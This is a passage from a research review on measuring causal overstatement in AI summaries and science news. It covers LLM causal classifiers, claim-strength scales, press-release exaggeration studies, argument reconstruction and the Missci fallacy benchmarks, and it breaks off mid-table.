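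In later tests, models also labeled too many sentences as causal. Naduvilakandy and colleagues asked five models whether sentences were causal. On one of their three datasets, GPT-3.5 without examples had a recall of 0.95 but a precision of 0.40, so six in ten of the sentences it called causal were not. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.72. With up to 20 example sentences chosen for similar meaning or similar linking phrases, GPT-4o's precision rose to 0.89 and its recall rose from 0.88 to 0.98.

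Examples don't always help. When they were chosen by meaning alone, the precision of the smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 0.47 to 0.36. All the stored examples were causal sentences, which may have made the model more likely to answer yes. They also came from the training sets of the same datasets as the test sentences, so a checker who writes examples from scratch would probably gain less from them.

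The largest recent measurement comes from Kunle-John and colleagues. Their annotators read 30,000 passages of two to five sentences from PubMed abstracts and found no causal relation in 26,055 of them, or 87%, even though the team had searched for abstracts with the word "causality". The best prompted model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.64. Those figures imply how often it reported a cause in a passage where the annotators had found none:

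recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (causal passages / non-causal passages)
= 0.64 × 0.70 / 0.30 × (3,945 / 26,055) ≈ 0.23.

The same calculation gives about 70% for the weakest prompted model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For the fine-tuned PubMedBERT, the rate was 4.2%.

Part of that gap exists because PubMedBERT had learned the annotators' conventions from half of the passages, while the prompted models had only instructions and at most a few examples. The conventions were also debatable. Before discussing their disagreements, pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on whether a passage was causal, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Annotators counted one passage as causal because a medical test was well tolerated and the authors "consequently" supported using it, which is a reason for a decision rather than a link between an influence and an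 outcome. The tests covered only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

Researchers call the tendency causal hallucination. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) describes it as mistaking an association in meaning for a causal link, and reports that it persists even after fine-tuning. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this may be because people mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but rarely write that two events are unrelated, so models see few examples of text that rules out a causal link.

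Anuyah and colleagues tested 13 open models and found signs that they rely on causal words. The model that was best at detection scored 66% on single sentences without causal markers but 48% on single sentences with them, where the non-causal examples included decoys such as "The cause of the rash is unknown". The human annotators correctly identified 95% of the causal examples. But they had instructions to mark any doubtful case as non-causal, so some of the models' false alarms may be sentences reasonable people would disagree about.

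### What "associated with" implies

The scale gives "associated with" a 1, but many readers take it to mean more. *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 leading health journals. For each abstract, reviewers found the sentence that linked the main exposure to the main outcome and rated how strongly it implied a cause. They rated the causal implication as absent in 14% of these sentences, weak in 34%, moderate in 33% and strong in 19%. The main linking word was "associate" in 46% of abstracts and "cause" in only nine abstracts.

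When the reviewers rated words on their own, 26 of 47 judged that "associate" carried at least some causal implication. Such judgments were more common in context, where reviewers found some causal implication in 79% of the linking sentences that used the word. Haber and colleagues suspect that researchers have used "association" as a polite substitute for "cause" for so long that it no longer means only association. The reviewers had volunteered for a project on causal language, so they may have been quicker than most readers to suspect a hidden causal claim.

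The study also shows why recommendations need their own grade. Reviewers found a recommendation in 400 of the abstracts and rated how far it depended on a causal relationship. In 44.5% of these, the recommendation implied more causation than the finding. In 40.3% the two matched, and in 15.3% the recommendation implied less. A detector that graded only the findings would understate the causal message of almost half of the abstracts with recommendations.

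Even with training and guidance, two reviewers in the study by Haber and colleagues gave a linking sentence the same rating only 35% of the time. The two annotators who tested Yu and colleagues' scale on 30 abstracts agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.98. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, since Yu and colleagues gave annotators categories tied to particular words, while Haber and colleagues asked reviewers what a sentence implied. Claim strength is easier to rate consistently because it leaves out some of what readers infer.

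### Wording that is hard to grade

"Predicts" gets a 1. Statisticians use it for any variable that helps to guess another, and Yu and colleagues list "predictor" as a sign of association, but Haber's reviewers rated "predict" as more causal than "link" or "associate". The word can also mean "forecasts", as in "the model predicts that anxiety will fall if schools ban phones". That sentence gets a 2, because it forecasts the result of an action but attributes the forecast to a model.

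"Linked to" also gets a 1, and it leaves the direction open. Anuyah and colleagues use "The article links coffee to longevity" as an example of how a causal marker doesn't always signal a causal claim. An extraction program may still record coffee as the cause because coffee comes first in the sentence. For a claim of strength 1, the program should record the two variables without labeling either as the cause.

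A search for "effect" can't distinguish causal claims from mentions of "effect size", a statistical term for the size of a difference or association, whatever its cause. "The gap in anxiety had a small effect size" gets a 1. "Social media had a small effect on anxiety" gets a 3 because it states outright that social media affects anxiety, and "small" only describes how much.

A hedge's effect on the grade depends on which words it modifies. In "social media use may raise anxiety", the hedge applies to a causal claim, so the grade is 2. In "social media use may be associated with anxiety", it applies to an association, so the grade stays at 1. Adding more hedges doesn't lower a causal claim below 2. For example, "these results suggest that heavy use might possibly contribute to anxiety" still proposes a cause. In "social media, which may be addictive, raises anxiety", the hedge applies only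 to addiction, so the claim about anxiety remains a 3.

Researchers disagree about how to grade the word "can". *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), which builds on the 2019 classifier, treats "can" followed by a causal verb as a direct cause. The instructions in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* describe "can" as a sign that a finding is limited in some way but mostly certain. Either rule works if the checker applies it consistently. The 2025 study also merged hedged causes with associations, on the grounds that general readers have trouble telling them apart. A merged scale is suitable for counting direct claims, but it would not show a difference if an AI summary changed "is associated with" to "may raise".

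Many programs mistake denials of causation for causal claims. Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, found that existing datasets leave out statements that deny a causal relationship, or even label them as supporting one. Models trained without such statements tended to make this mistake, and adding them to the training data largely fixed it. On the four-step scale, "social media does not raise anxiety" should get a 3 with a note that it is negative, because a one-day survey can neither establish an effect nor rule one out. "We found no association between social media use and anxiety" is a negative claim of strength 1. Haber's reviewers also had trouble with null findings, though their guidance told them to rate the causal implication separately from the size of the result.

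Writers often attribute a causal claim to someone else. Anuyah and colleagues told their annotators to treat reported claims as non-causal, and their prompt gave "studies show" as an example. That rule makes sense for collecting established facts, but it would leave a serious gap in a checker of AI briefings, because "studies show that social media raises anxiety" is a natural way to assert a cause. The checker should grade the reported claim as a 3 and record who made it. "Many parents believe that social media raises anxiety" is different because the writer doesn't vouch for the belief. But if the next sentence recommends a phone limit, the writer is relying on the belief.

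Causal links spread over two sentences are the easiest to miss. Anuyah and colleagues give the example of a patient who has an infection and whose temperature rose, described in two short sentences with no linking word. Their best detector scored 34% on unmarked links of this kind. PubMedBERT found 84% of Kunle-John and colleagues' passages with at least one explicitly marked cause, but only 50% of those whose causes were all implicit. Even explicit sentences can mislead when graded separately. Yu and colleagues noticed conclusions in which one sentence reported a correlation and the next restated it as a cause. A checker would grade these sentences 1 and 3, and must then notice that both describe the same result.

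### Choosing a classifier or a judge model

A fine-tuned classifier is much cheaper to run than a judge model, a large language model used to grade text. BioBERT has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. A classifier also gives a sentence the same grade each time. But it needs hundreds or thousands of graded sentences from similar texts to train on, and someone has to retrain it if the definition of a grade changes. A judge model can use the whole briefing to identify who "these pupils" are, and it can apply a new rule about "can" or "studies show" as soon as someone adds it to the prompt.

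A judge's prior beliefs may interfere with its grades. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning* (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios with too little information to establish a cause, and every model systematically inferred causes anyway. A judge that already believes social media harms teenagers might read "heavy users report higher anxiety" as a causal claim. The prompt should therefore instruct the judge to grade what the sentence states, regardless of whether it is true, and to quote the linking phrase and any hedge before grading.

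A judge can grade all five sentences in one briefing, so adding a classifier would save almost nothing. For a large collection, Kunle-John and colleagues suggest using a fine-tuned model as a first filter. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 sentences contain causal claims, and the filter has the error rates of the 2019 classifier. It would pass about 1,200 sentences to the judge, including roughly 320 false alarms that the judge could remove. It would also drop about 110 causal claims. Implicit claims are the most likely to be dropped, so the judge should also grade a random sample of the rejected sentences.

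## Comparing a retelling with its source in science communication

A checker that can grade single sentences can also compare an AI system's wording with that of the document it summarised. Researchers developed this comparison, which applies the source standard, more than a decade ago for press releases and news stories written by people.

### The paired method

The comparison covers one finding at a time. A checker picks a finding in the retelling, locates the same finding in the source, and grades the two sentences separately. If r is the claim strength in the retelling and s is the claim strength in the source, the retelling

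- exaggerates if r > s,
- keeps the strength if r = s,
- understates if r < s.

In the invented briefing, "Social media use raises anxiety" has r = 3 and s = 1, so it exaggerates the source's claim. "These pupils report slightly higher anxiety than their classmates" has r = 1, so it matches the strength of that claim.

Before grading, the checker has to decide which sentence represents the source. A paper may report an association in its abstract but use a causal verb such as "increases" in its discussion. A causal headline about that paper counts as an exaggeration if s is based on the abstract, but not if s is based on the strongest sentence anywhere in the paper, even if that sentence is one careless line.

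Some claims, such as the briefing's recommendation about phones, have no counterpart in the source. A checker that skipped these claims would miss one of the briefing's two overstatements, so the checker should report "no match" as a fourth outcome.

### Press releases and the news that follows

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 health research press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it was based on and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all. Coding one set of documents took three to four hours. A second person coded about a quarter of the material, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

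Their seven-step scale separated "associated with" from the vaguer "linked to", and "can increase" from "increases". For a journal article, the coders took the strongest statement in the abstract or discussion. For press releases and news, they used the title and first two sentences, where writers usually put the main claim.

Of the 182 press releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger claim than the article did, as did 39% of the 261 news stories about such research. When the press release was exaggerated, 81% of the stories were too, compared with 18% when it was not. The odds of an exaggerated story were therefore about 4.3 to 1 after an exaggerated release and 0.22 to 1 otherwise, an odds ratio of about 20. With 92 stories in the first group and 169 in the second, these percentages imply that about seven in ten exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release.

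*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* extended the method to 534 press releases from major journals, with broadly similar results. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with press releases from 2014 and 2015, this time with two people coding everything. The figures for causal claims hardly changed. 82% of news stories were exaggerated when the press release was, compared with 16% when it was not.

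The results for advice did change in the replication. In 2011, 58% of news stories contained exaggerated advice when the press release did, compared with 17% when it didn't. In the replication, the figures were 49% and 60%, and the difference could have been due to chance. Bratton and colleagues attribute the change to how exaggerated advice was defined. Suppose a study finds that people who eat chocolate have less of some disease, and a journalist adds a warning not to eat too much of it. Under the coding rules, the warning is exaggerated advice because the paper gave no advice, even though it makes the story more cautious. A checker of AI briefings can avoid the problem by grading the causal claim that the advice depends on, instead of counting any new advice as an error.

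The measured rate of exaggeration also depends on the scale. In tests, readers didn't consistently rank "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" by strength, so the Cardiff University group behind these studies later stopped counting a move from one to another as an exaggeration. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that a reanalysis along these lines found causal overstatement in 19% of the same 2011 press releases, compared with 33% under the original scale. The four-step scale falls between the two versions, because it ignores a change from "associated with" to "linked to" but counts a change to "might cause".

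### Whether press releases cause the exaggeration

Sumner and colleagues observed that exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news stories go together, but they warn against concluding that one causes the other. Some journal articles may invite exaggeration, for example because the topic is exciting or the discussion section is suggestive, and a press officer and a journalist could then each overstate the result independently. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because news stories share quotations and study details with press releases, which shows that journalists do draw on them.

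*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested the causal claim with a randomised trial. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before publication. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence, with cautious verbs for observational studies and direct ones for experiments. The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

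In the group with suggestions, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% in the other group, a small but statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, which is consistent with no effect.

The trial had little room to find a larger effect because the press offices had already become more careful. Without suggestions, 82% of the main claims in press releases matched the evidence, and with suggestions 91% did. When the researchers ignored the random groups and sorted press releases by their final wording, main claims in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time if the press release did and 39% if it did not. If the wording of press releases caused that whole 28-point gap, improving 9% of press releases would improve about 0.09 × 28 = 2.5% of news claims, close to the 2 points observed. The result for main claims is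 therefore about as consistent with press releases strongly influencing the news as with their having no influence. The comparison by final wording is observational, so it has the same weakness as the 2014 study.

The cause of an exaggeration matters less for detection than it does for press officers. Sumner's figures help locate errors, because an exaggerated news story was usually based on an exaggerated press release. An AI system that summarises a press release or a news story may likewise repeat a claim that is not in the journal article.

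### Grading the evidence as well

The press release studies didn't assess whether any claim was justified. In *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018) assessed this and also compared news coverage with the studies it described. Their review, known as CLAIMS, covered the 50 health studies whose news coverage people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, and 64 news articles about them. Noah Haber also led the later study of linking words in health journals.

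Two reviewers, drawn at random from 21 people trained in causal inference, assessed each study, and a third then wrote the final review. The reviewers rated how strongly the study supported a causal conclusion on a five-point scale, considering confounding, missing data, statistical methods and whether the result would apply to other people. They rated the causal language in the study and in the news on a three-point scale.

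The news used stronger causal language than the study in 35 of the 64 articles (55%), equally strong language in 25 (39%) and weaker language in 4 (6%). The reviewers judged the language too strong in 48% of the news articles and 34% of the studies. They rated 70% of the studies as low or very low in strength of causal inference and 6% as high or very high, although 14% were randomised trials.

These judgements cover more than causal framing. A sound trial of a narrow group could lose marks because its results might not apply elsewhere, which is the separate error of overgeneralizing. The ratings were also partly subjective. Two reviewers gave a study the same rating for causal strength 58% of the time, and for the strength of its language only 47% of the time. The sample consists of the most popular stories, so it can't show how often news in general exaggerates.

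Reviewers in CLAIMS also found that, in 58% of the news articles, journalists had misreported the question, results, intervention or population of the study they covered. In some of these cases, a program that assumes both sentences describe the same finding would compare grades for two different claims.

Other reviews of health news report rates of about half, but they don't all count the same thing. *Quality of information in news media reports* estimates, under the trials-only norm, that 51% of news reports make causal claims based on non-randomised studies. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) applied the paired method, with five categories, to medical news for German physicians. According to Bratton and colleagues, 45% of the headlines in that study made stronger claims than the journal articles behind them.

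### Automating the comparison

Checking a study by hand takes three hours or more, so people can't check AI summaries in bulk. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned the paired method into a task for a program. The program takes one sentence from an abstract and one from the press release about the same paper, and outputs "downplays", "same" or "exaggerates". They built a dataset of 663 pairs from the human grades in the 2014 study and its 2019 replication. The press release exaggerates the claim in 144 pairs, downplays it in 113 and keeps its strength in 406.

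A program that labeled all of these pairs "same" would be right 61% of the time but would detect no exaggerations. Wright and Augenstein therefore averaged the F1 score over the three labels, and on that measure the program would score only about 0.25.

They tried two approaches. In direct comparison, a model reads both sentences and picks a label. In grading first, a model assigns a claim strength to each sentence, and the program compares the grades. Direct comparison needs matched pairs for training, which are scarce, while grading first can use any graded sentences, including those from Yu and colleagues in the previous section.

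A standard model for direct comparison, fine-tuned on only 100 pairs, scored 0.29, barely better than always answering "same". Wright and Augenstein instead used few-shot learning, which needs only a small number of examples. They rewrote each pair as a short text with a gap, roughly "Scientists claim A. Reporters claim B. The reporters' claims are ...", and had the model fill the gap. Words such as "false" counted as "exaggerates", "identical" as "same" and "preliminary" as "downplays". A language model has already learned which words fit such gaps, so it needs fewer examples. Several models trained this way then labelled thousands of unlabelled pairs, and a final model learned from those labels. This raised the score to 0.39, and training on both tasks together raised it to 0.47.

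Grading first did better throughout. With 200 graded sentences, standard fine-tuning scored 0.49 and the combined few-shot method scored 0.57. With 4,500 sentences, the combined method reached 0.61.

Part of this advantage comes from how the test works. The correct labels come from comparing human grades, and the program only has to get the direction right. If the human grades for claim strength are 1 for an abstract and 3 for the press release, a program that grades them 0 and 2 gets both grades wrong but still gives the correct label, "exaggerates". A detector's developers should therefore report the accuracy of both the grades and the final labels.

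Pairs were easiest for the programs when both sentences stated an association, or when an association in the abstract became something stronger. Pairs with direct causal claims were hardest, especially when one sentence was direct and the other hedged. Changing "is associated with" to "raises" is therefore easier to detect than changing "may raise" to "raises". The few-shot method helped most with the difficult pairs, but they remained the hardest. Such a detector is likely to miss an AI summary that exaggerates only by removing a "may".

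The test also didn't involve finding matching sentences, because people had already chosen them. Wright and his co-authors addressed that step in 2022 with a dataset of sentence pairs, scored from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same) by how closely they report the same finding.

### More than one kind of distortion

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* covers 800 closely matched pairs from that dataset, with scores above 4, in medicine, psychology, biology and computer science. Each pair consists of a finding in a paper and a version of it in the news or on Twitter. Annotators with a degree in the relevant field or a closely related one labelled each finding's causal relation and how certain it sounded. They also judged which version was more general and which findings were more sensational.

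One pair shows why these need separate labels. The paper reports that fathers' conversations about weight were associated with dieting and unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The retelling suggests that parents who talk to their kids about weight could cause eating disorders. The word "could" makes the retelling less certain than the paper, but the retelling also turns an association into a cause and extends the finding from fathers to all parents. A checker that measured only confidence would score the retelling as more cautious than the paper. On the four-step scale, the claim goes from 1 to 2, which is an exaggeration.

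The causal relation changed in 54% of the pairs. A minority of these changes were exaggerations that should worry a school district. In 14% of news pairs and 12% of tweets, the paper stated a correlation or stated that there was no relation, while the retelling stated a cause. Retellings were also more general than the paper in 43% of news pairs and 67% of tweets.

The 54% is probably too high, because the annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on causal relations (an average kappa of 0.21). The team combined several people's labels to reduce the noise, but an error in either sentence's label can still look like a change. Suppose a combined label is right 80% of the time, and the errors are spread evenly across the other three categories. A retelling with the same true label as its source would then receive a different label about 35% of the time.

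The task was hard for programs too. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of about the same size as BioBERT, scored an average F1 of 0.57 on the causal relation, and the best of three prompted models scored 0.46. The prompted models were Llama 2 and two Mistral models from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. When the team applied its best classifiers to about 107,000 further pairs, most news reports kept the paper's causal relation, whereas tweets often changed it. The smaller hand-labelled sample had shown no such difference between news reports and tweets in shifts towards causal claims.

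### When the source already overclaims

All of these comparisons treat the source as the baseline, but the source may be wrong. Bratton and colleagues (2020) examined 168 journal articles based on correlational evidence and estimated that 40% already made causal claims. They excluded those articles from their comparison because a press release that repeats such a claim doesn't overstate its source. Among the rest, overstatement in press releases fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after the 2014 study drew attention to the problem, though they caution that the fall may be due to chance.

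The largest count comes from a University of Pennsylvania group. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues studied 194,631 cross-sectional articles and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, an average of 46% of articles from 1980 to 2024 used causal language in the title or abstract, and the annual rate rose from 20% in 2000 to 60%. The researchers also report that readers often take such wording as causal evidence.

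The news site Silicon Canals describes the method in detail. The group searched five ProQuest databases for terms associated with cross-sectional research, then removed studies that followed people over time or used a quasi-experimental design such as an instrumental variable. GPT-4o labelled a set of abstracts, and experts checked its labels. A smaller BERT model trained on those labels then classified the whole collection. GPT-4o's causal labels were usually right, but it missed some causal claims, which may have lowered the 46% slightly.

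The selection of studies creates a larger uncertainty. Two of the researchers read a sample of articles from prestigious journals and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. The other 32% may have had designs that justify stronger wording. In 20 elite journals, 43.2% of articles used causal language. If 32% of those journals' articles were also misclassified, and 60% of the misclassified articles used causal language, the rate among the truly cross-sectional articles would be (0.432 − 0.32 × 0.60) / 0.68, or about 35%.

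Misclassification alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Suppose the true rate had stayed at 20%, and every misclassified article used causal language. For the measured rate to reach 60%, half of the articles in 2024 would have to be misclassified, compared with none in 2000. A change in the mix of subjects could account for some of the rise, since the rate differs widely between fields. In 2024 it was 84% in business research and 46% in sociology.

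An abstract also doesn't always reflect the claims in the full paper. The group compared claims in 100 articles, 25 of which had purely descriptive abstracts. In 11 of those 25, the full text contained an unhedged causal claim, so the result of comparing a retelling with its source can depend on which part of the paper the checker uses.

Among 91,933 medical abstracts that stated some relationship, Wang and Yu found causal claims in 31.7%. After controlling for journal, year, study design and more than 1,400 subject terms, they found that the odds of causal wording were about 1.9 times as high for Italian teams as for US teams. The odds were about 6% higher when the last author was male, but did not differ detectably by the first author's gender. The regression still has confounders. For instance, many authors write in a second language and may choose "increases" because it is simpler.

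As expected, cross-sectional studies had about 29% lower odds of causal wording than other studies. Wang and Yu found slightly less causal language in higher-ranked journals, but in the social science collection, the rate was 54% in journals above the median rank and 43% in those below it. Some leading medical journals restrict causal words in observational studies, which may explain part of the difference.

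The paired method alone can therefore miss most of the overstatements in a set of summaries. Suppose an AI system summarises 100 cross-sectional papers, 46 of whose abstracts make a direct causal claim that the data can't support. The system repeats those 46 claims and presents 10 of the other 54 findings as causal. The paired method gives an exaggeration rate of 10%, but 56% of the summaries overstate the evidence. If a more careful system rewrote the 46 claims as associations, the method would count those corrections as understatements.

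One remedy is to compare a claim with the paper's methods and results instead of its abstract. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a detector that does this for machine learning papers. It takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, retrieves relevant passages, tables and figures, and gives the claim an overstatement score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. In a demonstration, they kept the evidence fixed and changed only the claim's wording. A claim to "formally prove" a result that had only been observed scored 0.85, and a version beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

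The detector learned from scores that eight language models gave, based partly on the papers' peer reviews. On 30 examples, these scores agreed fairly well with the ratings of two human experts (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters agreed with the reference scores better (0.58) than the best of the much larger models without that training (0.49). But the reference scores come mostly from other models and cover every kind of overstatement, so these results don't show how well the detector would catch a causal one. James and colleagues also assess a claim only against the evidence in its own paper. If a survey never measured or mentioned bullying, the detector would have to recognise the missing confounder without help from the text.

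## Reconstructing an argument and its unstated causal premises

The survey report doesn't cover phones or what schools should do, so a checker has no sentence to compare with the briefing's recommendation. The checker can still work out which assumptions would have to be true for the survey to support the recommendation, write them down, and grade them like any other claim.

### Finding the parts of an argument

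Argument mining means automatically identifying claims, the premises offered for them, and the relations between the two. *ArgBench* (2026), a set of argumentation tests for language models, describes four steps. The program first marks stretches of text that play a role in an argument, then classifies each one, for example as a claim or a premise. Next it identifies which belong to the same argument, and finally labels the relation between them, usually as support or attack.

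When analyzing the briefing, a program might set aside the first two sentences as background. The third, about slightly higher anxiety, supports the fourth, "Social media use raises anxiety", which in turn supports the recommendation. The fourth sentence is therefore a claim in one step and a premise in the next.

Some systems go straight to the relations. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) classifies every pair of sentences as support, attack or neither. The briefing has 10 pairs, but a report of 100 sentences has 4,950. On 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates, larger reasoning models with no task-specific training did better than smaller fine-tuned ones. A likely reason, given in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025), is that models trained for this task learn datasets rather than arguments.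 But according to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), prompted models give answers that depend on how the prompt is worded, and they have trouble recognising implicit criticism.

Argument mining extracts what a text contains. The assumption that connects a survey to a phone limit may not be in the text, so a person or a model has to write it.

### Warrants and critical questions

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the assumption that connects evidence to a claim a warrant. In his best-known example, from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda and the claim is that Harry is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. Toulmin's model also includes backing, which is the reason to trust the warrant (here, the nationality laws), and rebuttals, which are exceptions such as having two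 foreign parents. Writers often leave the warrant out because readers supply it without noticing.

Douglas Walton, who studied everyday reasoning, catalogued common patterns of argument, which he called schemes. One of them runs from correlation to cause:

- Premise: there is a positive correlation between A and B.
- Conclusion: A causes B.

Walton treated this scheme as a way to reach a reasonable presumption, not as a fallacy. The presumption holds until someone asks a critical question that the arguer can't answer. Walton's lists of these questions vary in length, but they cover whether the correlation is real, whether it could be a coincidence, whether B might cause A instead (reverse causation), and whether a third factor might cause both (confounding).

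A recommendation needs another scheme, called practical reasoning, in which someone has a goal, an action would achieve it, and they should therefore take the action. The questions to ask are whether the action would work, what other effects it would have, and whether another action would work better.

### The briefing's recommendation, premise by premise

Applied to "Schools and parents should limit phone use to reduce anxiety", the two schemes give a chain of five premises.

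| Premise | In the briefing? | Critical question | Answer from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy social media users are more anxious than other pupils. | Stated | Is the association real? | Yes among those who answered (5.6 against 4.8), but 600 pupils did not. |
| Social media use raises anxiety. | Stated | Could a third factor or reverse causation explain the association? | Yes. Bullying could account for the whole gap, and the order of events is unknown. |
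| Using social media less would lower anxiety. | Unstated | Would removing the cause undo the effect? | Unknown. The survey did not follow anyone who cut down. |
| Limiting phones would make pupils use social media less. | Unstated | Would the action bring about the intended change? | Unknown. The survey did not cover phones. |
| The benefits would outweigh the harms. | Unstated | What else would the action do? | Unknown. |

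The second premise would also be unstated if the system had left out its explicit causal claim.

The third premise doesn't follow from the second, because an effect can continue after its cause is gone. Suppose some pupils lost friends a year ago because of heavy social media use and have been anxious since. Social media raised their anxiety, but a limit now would not bring the friends back. The fourth premise can also fail. In the experiments where young adults were told to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day, most participants exceeded the limit.

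A checker that looks only for correlation mistaken for causation will therefore miss part of the problem. Even a flawless study showing that social media raises anxiety would leave the last three premises unsupported.

### Missci: asking a model for the missing premise

*MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of reconstruction into a test for language models. Each item in the Missci dataset pairs a false health claim with a real study that people cited as proof. For the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, the cited study found only that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection of cultured cells with the coronavirus that causes SARS.

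Missci writes such an argument as an accurate premise p₀, a false claim c, and one or more fallacious premises p₁, p₂ and so on:

p₀ ⇏ c, but {p₀, p₁, p₂, ...} ⇒ c.

The arrow means strong support, not proof. For the hydroxychloroquine claim, one fallacious premise is that what works in cells also works in people, and another is that the two viruses respond alike. Each fills a separate gap between the study and the claim.

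Three master's students built the dataset from articles by HealthFeedback, an organisation that reviews health claims with the help of scientists. They reconstructed 184 arguments with 435 gaps. Some gaps had more than one possible premise, so the dataset contains 550 premises, each with one of nine fallacy labels.

The original list of labels included two causal errors. "False cause" means treating a regular association as causation. "Single cause" means assuming that removing one contributing factor would remove the outcome. These are close to the second and third premises of the phone recommendation. But the fact-checking articles often didn't give enough detail to tell the two errors apart, so the team merged them into "causal oversimplification". *MisSynth* (Poliakov and Shvai, 2025) counts 87 premises of this kind, or 16% of the total. A detector trained on the merged label could flag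 the briefing's advice but couldn't show the school district whether the problem is the causal claim or the expected benefit of a limit.

In the main test, a model received the claim, the accurate premise and the study detail that exposed the gap. It then had to write the fallacious premise and label it. GPT-4's first label was correct for 32% of the gaps, compared with 22% for Llama 2 and 13% for random guessing. When the models received the human-written premise and only had to label it, GPT-4's accuracy rose to as much as 77% and Llama 2's to 64%.

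Those figures understate how well GPT-4 wrote premises. The team read 240 of the models' answers and judged whether each premise would fill the gap in the argument. With its better prompt, GPT-4 wrote a suitable premise an estimated 87% of the time, but it both wrote a suitable premise and labelled the fallacy correctly only 50% of the time. Llama 2 wrote a suitable premise at most 23% of the time. For a checker of causal framing, the premise matters more than the label, because the checker can grade the premise against the evidence even if the fallacy is mislabelled.

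The test was easier than a checker's real task because the models were told that the claim was wrong and were given the one fact that showed why. That fact was paraphrased from an article written to explain the error to the public.

### MissciPlus: using the studies themselves

*Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2025) removes the second advantage by replacing the paraphrases with passages from the cited studies. The extended dataset, MissciPlus, covers 114 of the arguments. Two biology students judged whether the passage conveyed the paraphrased fact in each of 2,257 fact-passage pairs.

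They found a matching passage for 77% of the facts. The most common reason for failure, in 42% of the remaining cases, was that the fact concerned something the study had not done, such as including a group without masks. This is a serious limitation for detecting causal errors, because the reason to doubt a causal claim is often a confounder that the study never measured or mentioned.

The real passages also made reconstruction harder. GPT-4 Turbo found at most 33% of the annotated gaps when given paraphrases and 25% when given passages. With its best prompt in each setting, it found at least one gap in 62% of arguments from paraphrases and 50% from passages. A smaller model checked the answers against the annotations with about 80% accuracy, and this scoring did not count valid objections that the annotators had missed.

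The MissciPlus team also tested four ordinary fact-checking programs, which take a claim and some evidence and return a verdict. The team fine-tuned them on scientific claims, and they were right 82% to 91% of the time on the kinds of claims they had trained on. But they returned "supported" for 37% to 56% of the 84 false claims in the MissciPlus test set.

Large language models judged false claims less accurately when they were also given passages from the studies the claims misrepresented. From memory alone, GPT-4 called 4% of the claims true. With the passages, that share rose to 27%, and the share it called false fell from 68% to 34%. For Llama 3, the share called true rose from 8% to 44%.

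The models may have memorized published fact-checks of these claims, which would make their answers from memory look better than their reasoning. Evidence also made them more likely to accept both true and false claims. GPT-4 accepted 50% of a separate set of true claims from memory and 55% with evidence. Its acceptance of false claims rose more, so the gap between the two shrank from 46 percentage points to 28. A real study on the right topic made the model more likely to accept a false claim, which is also a reason for caution about retrieval grounding.

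### Results from 2025 and 2026

Fine-tuning has greatly improved the labelling step. Poliakov and Shvai had GPT-5 write 901 artificial fallacies based on 30 of the Missci arguments and the studies they misrepresent, then fine-tuned small models on these fallacies. This raised the F1 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on causal oversimplification from 0.49 to 0.82. The best fine-tuned model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average F1 of 0.72 over the nine labels, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. But the models received the fallacious premise as input, so the experiment didn't test whether they could write it.

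*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested newer models on the same 84 false claims. Each model could judge a claim correct, incorrect, or impossible to assess from the evidence. The table shows the share judged incorrect.

| Model | No study | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 33% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 20% | 45% |
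| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 40% | 73% |

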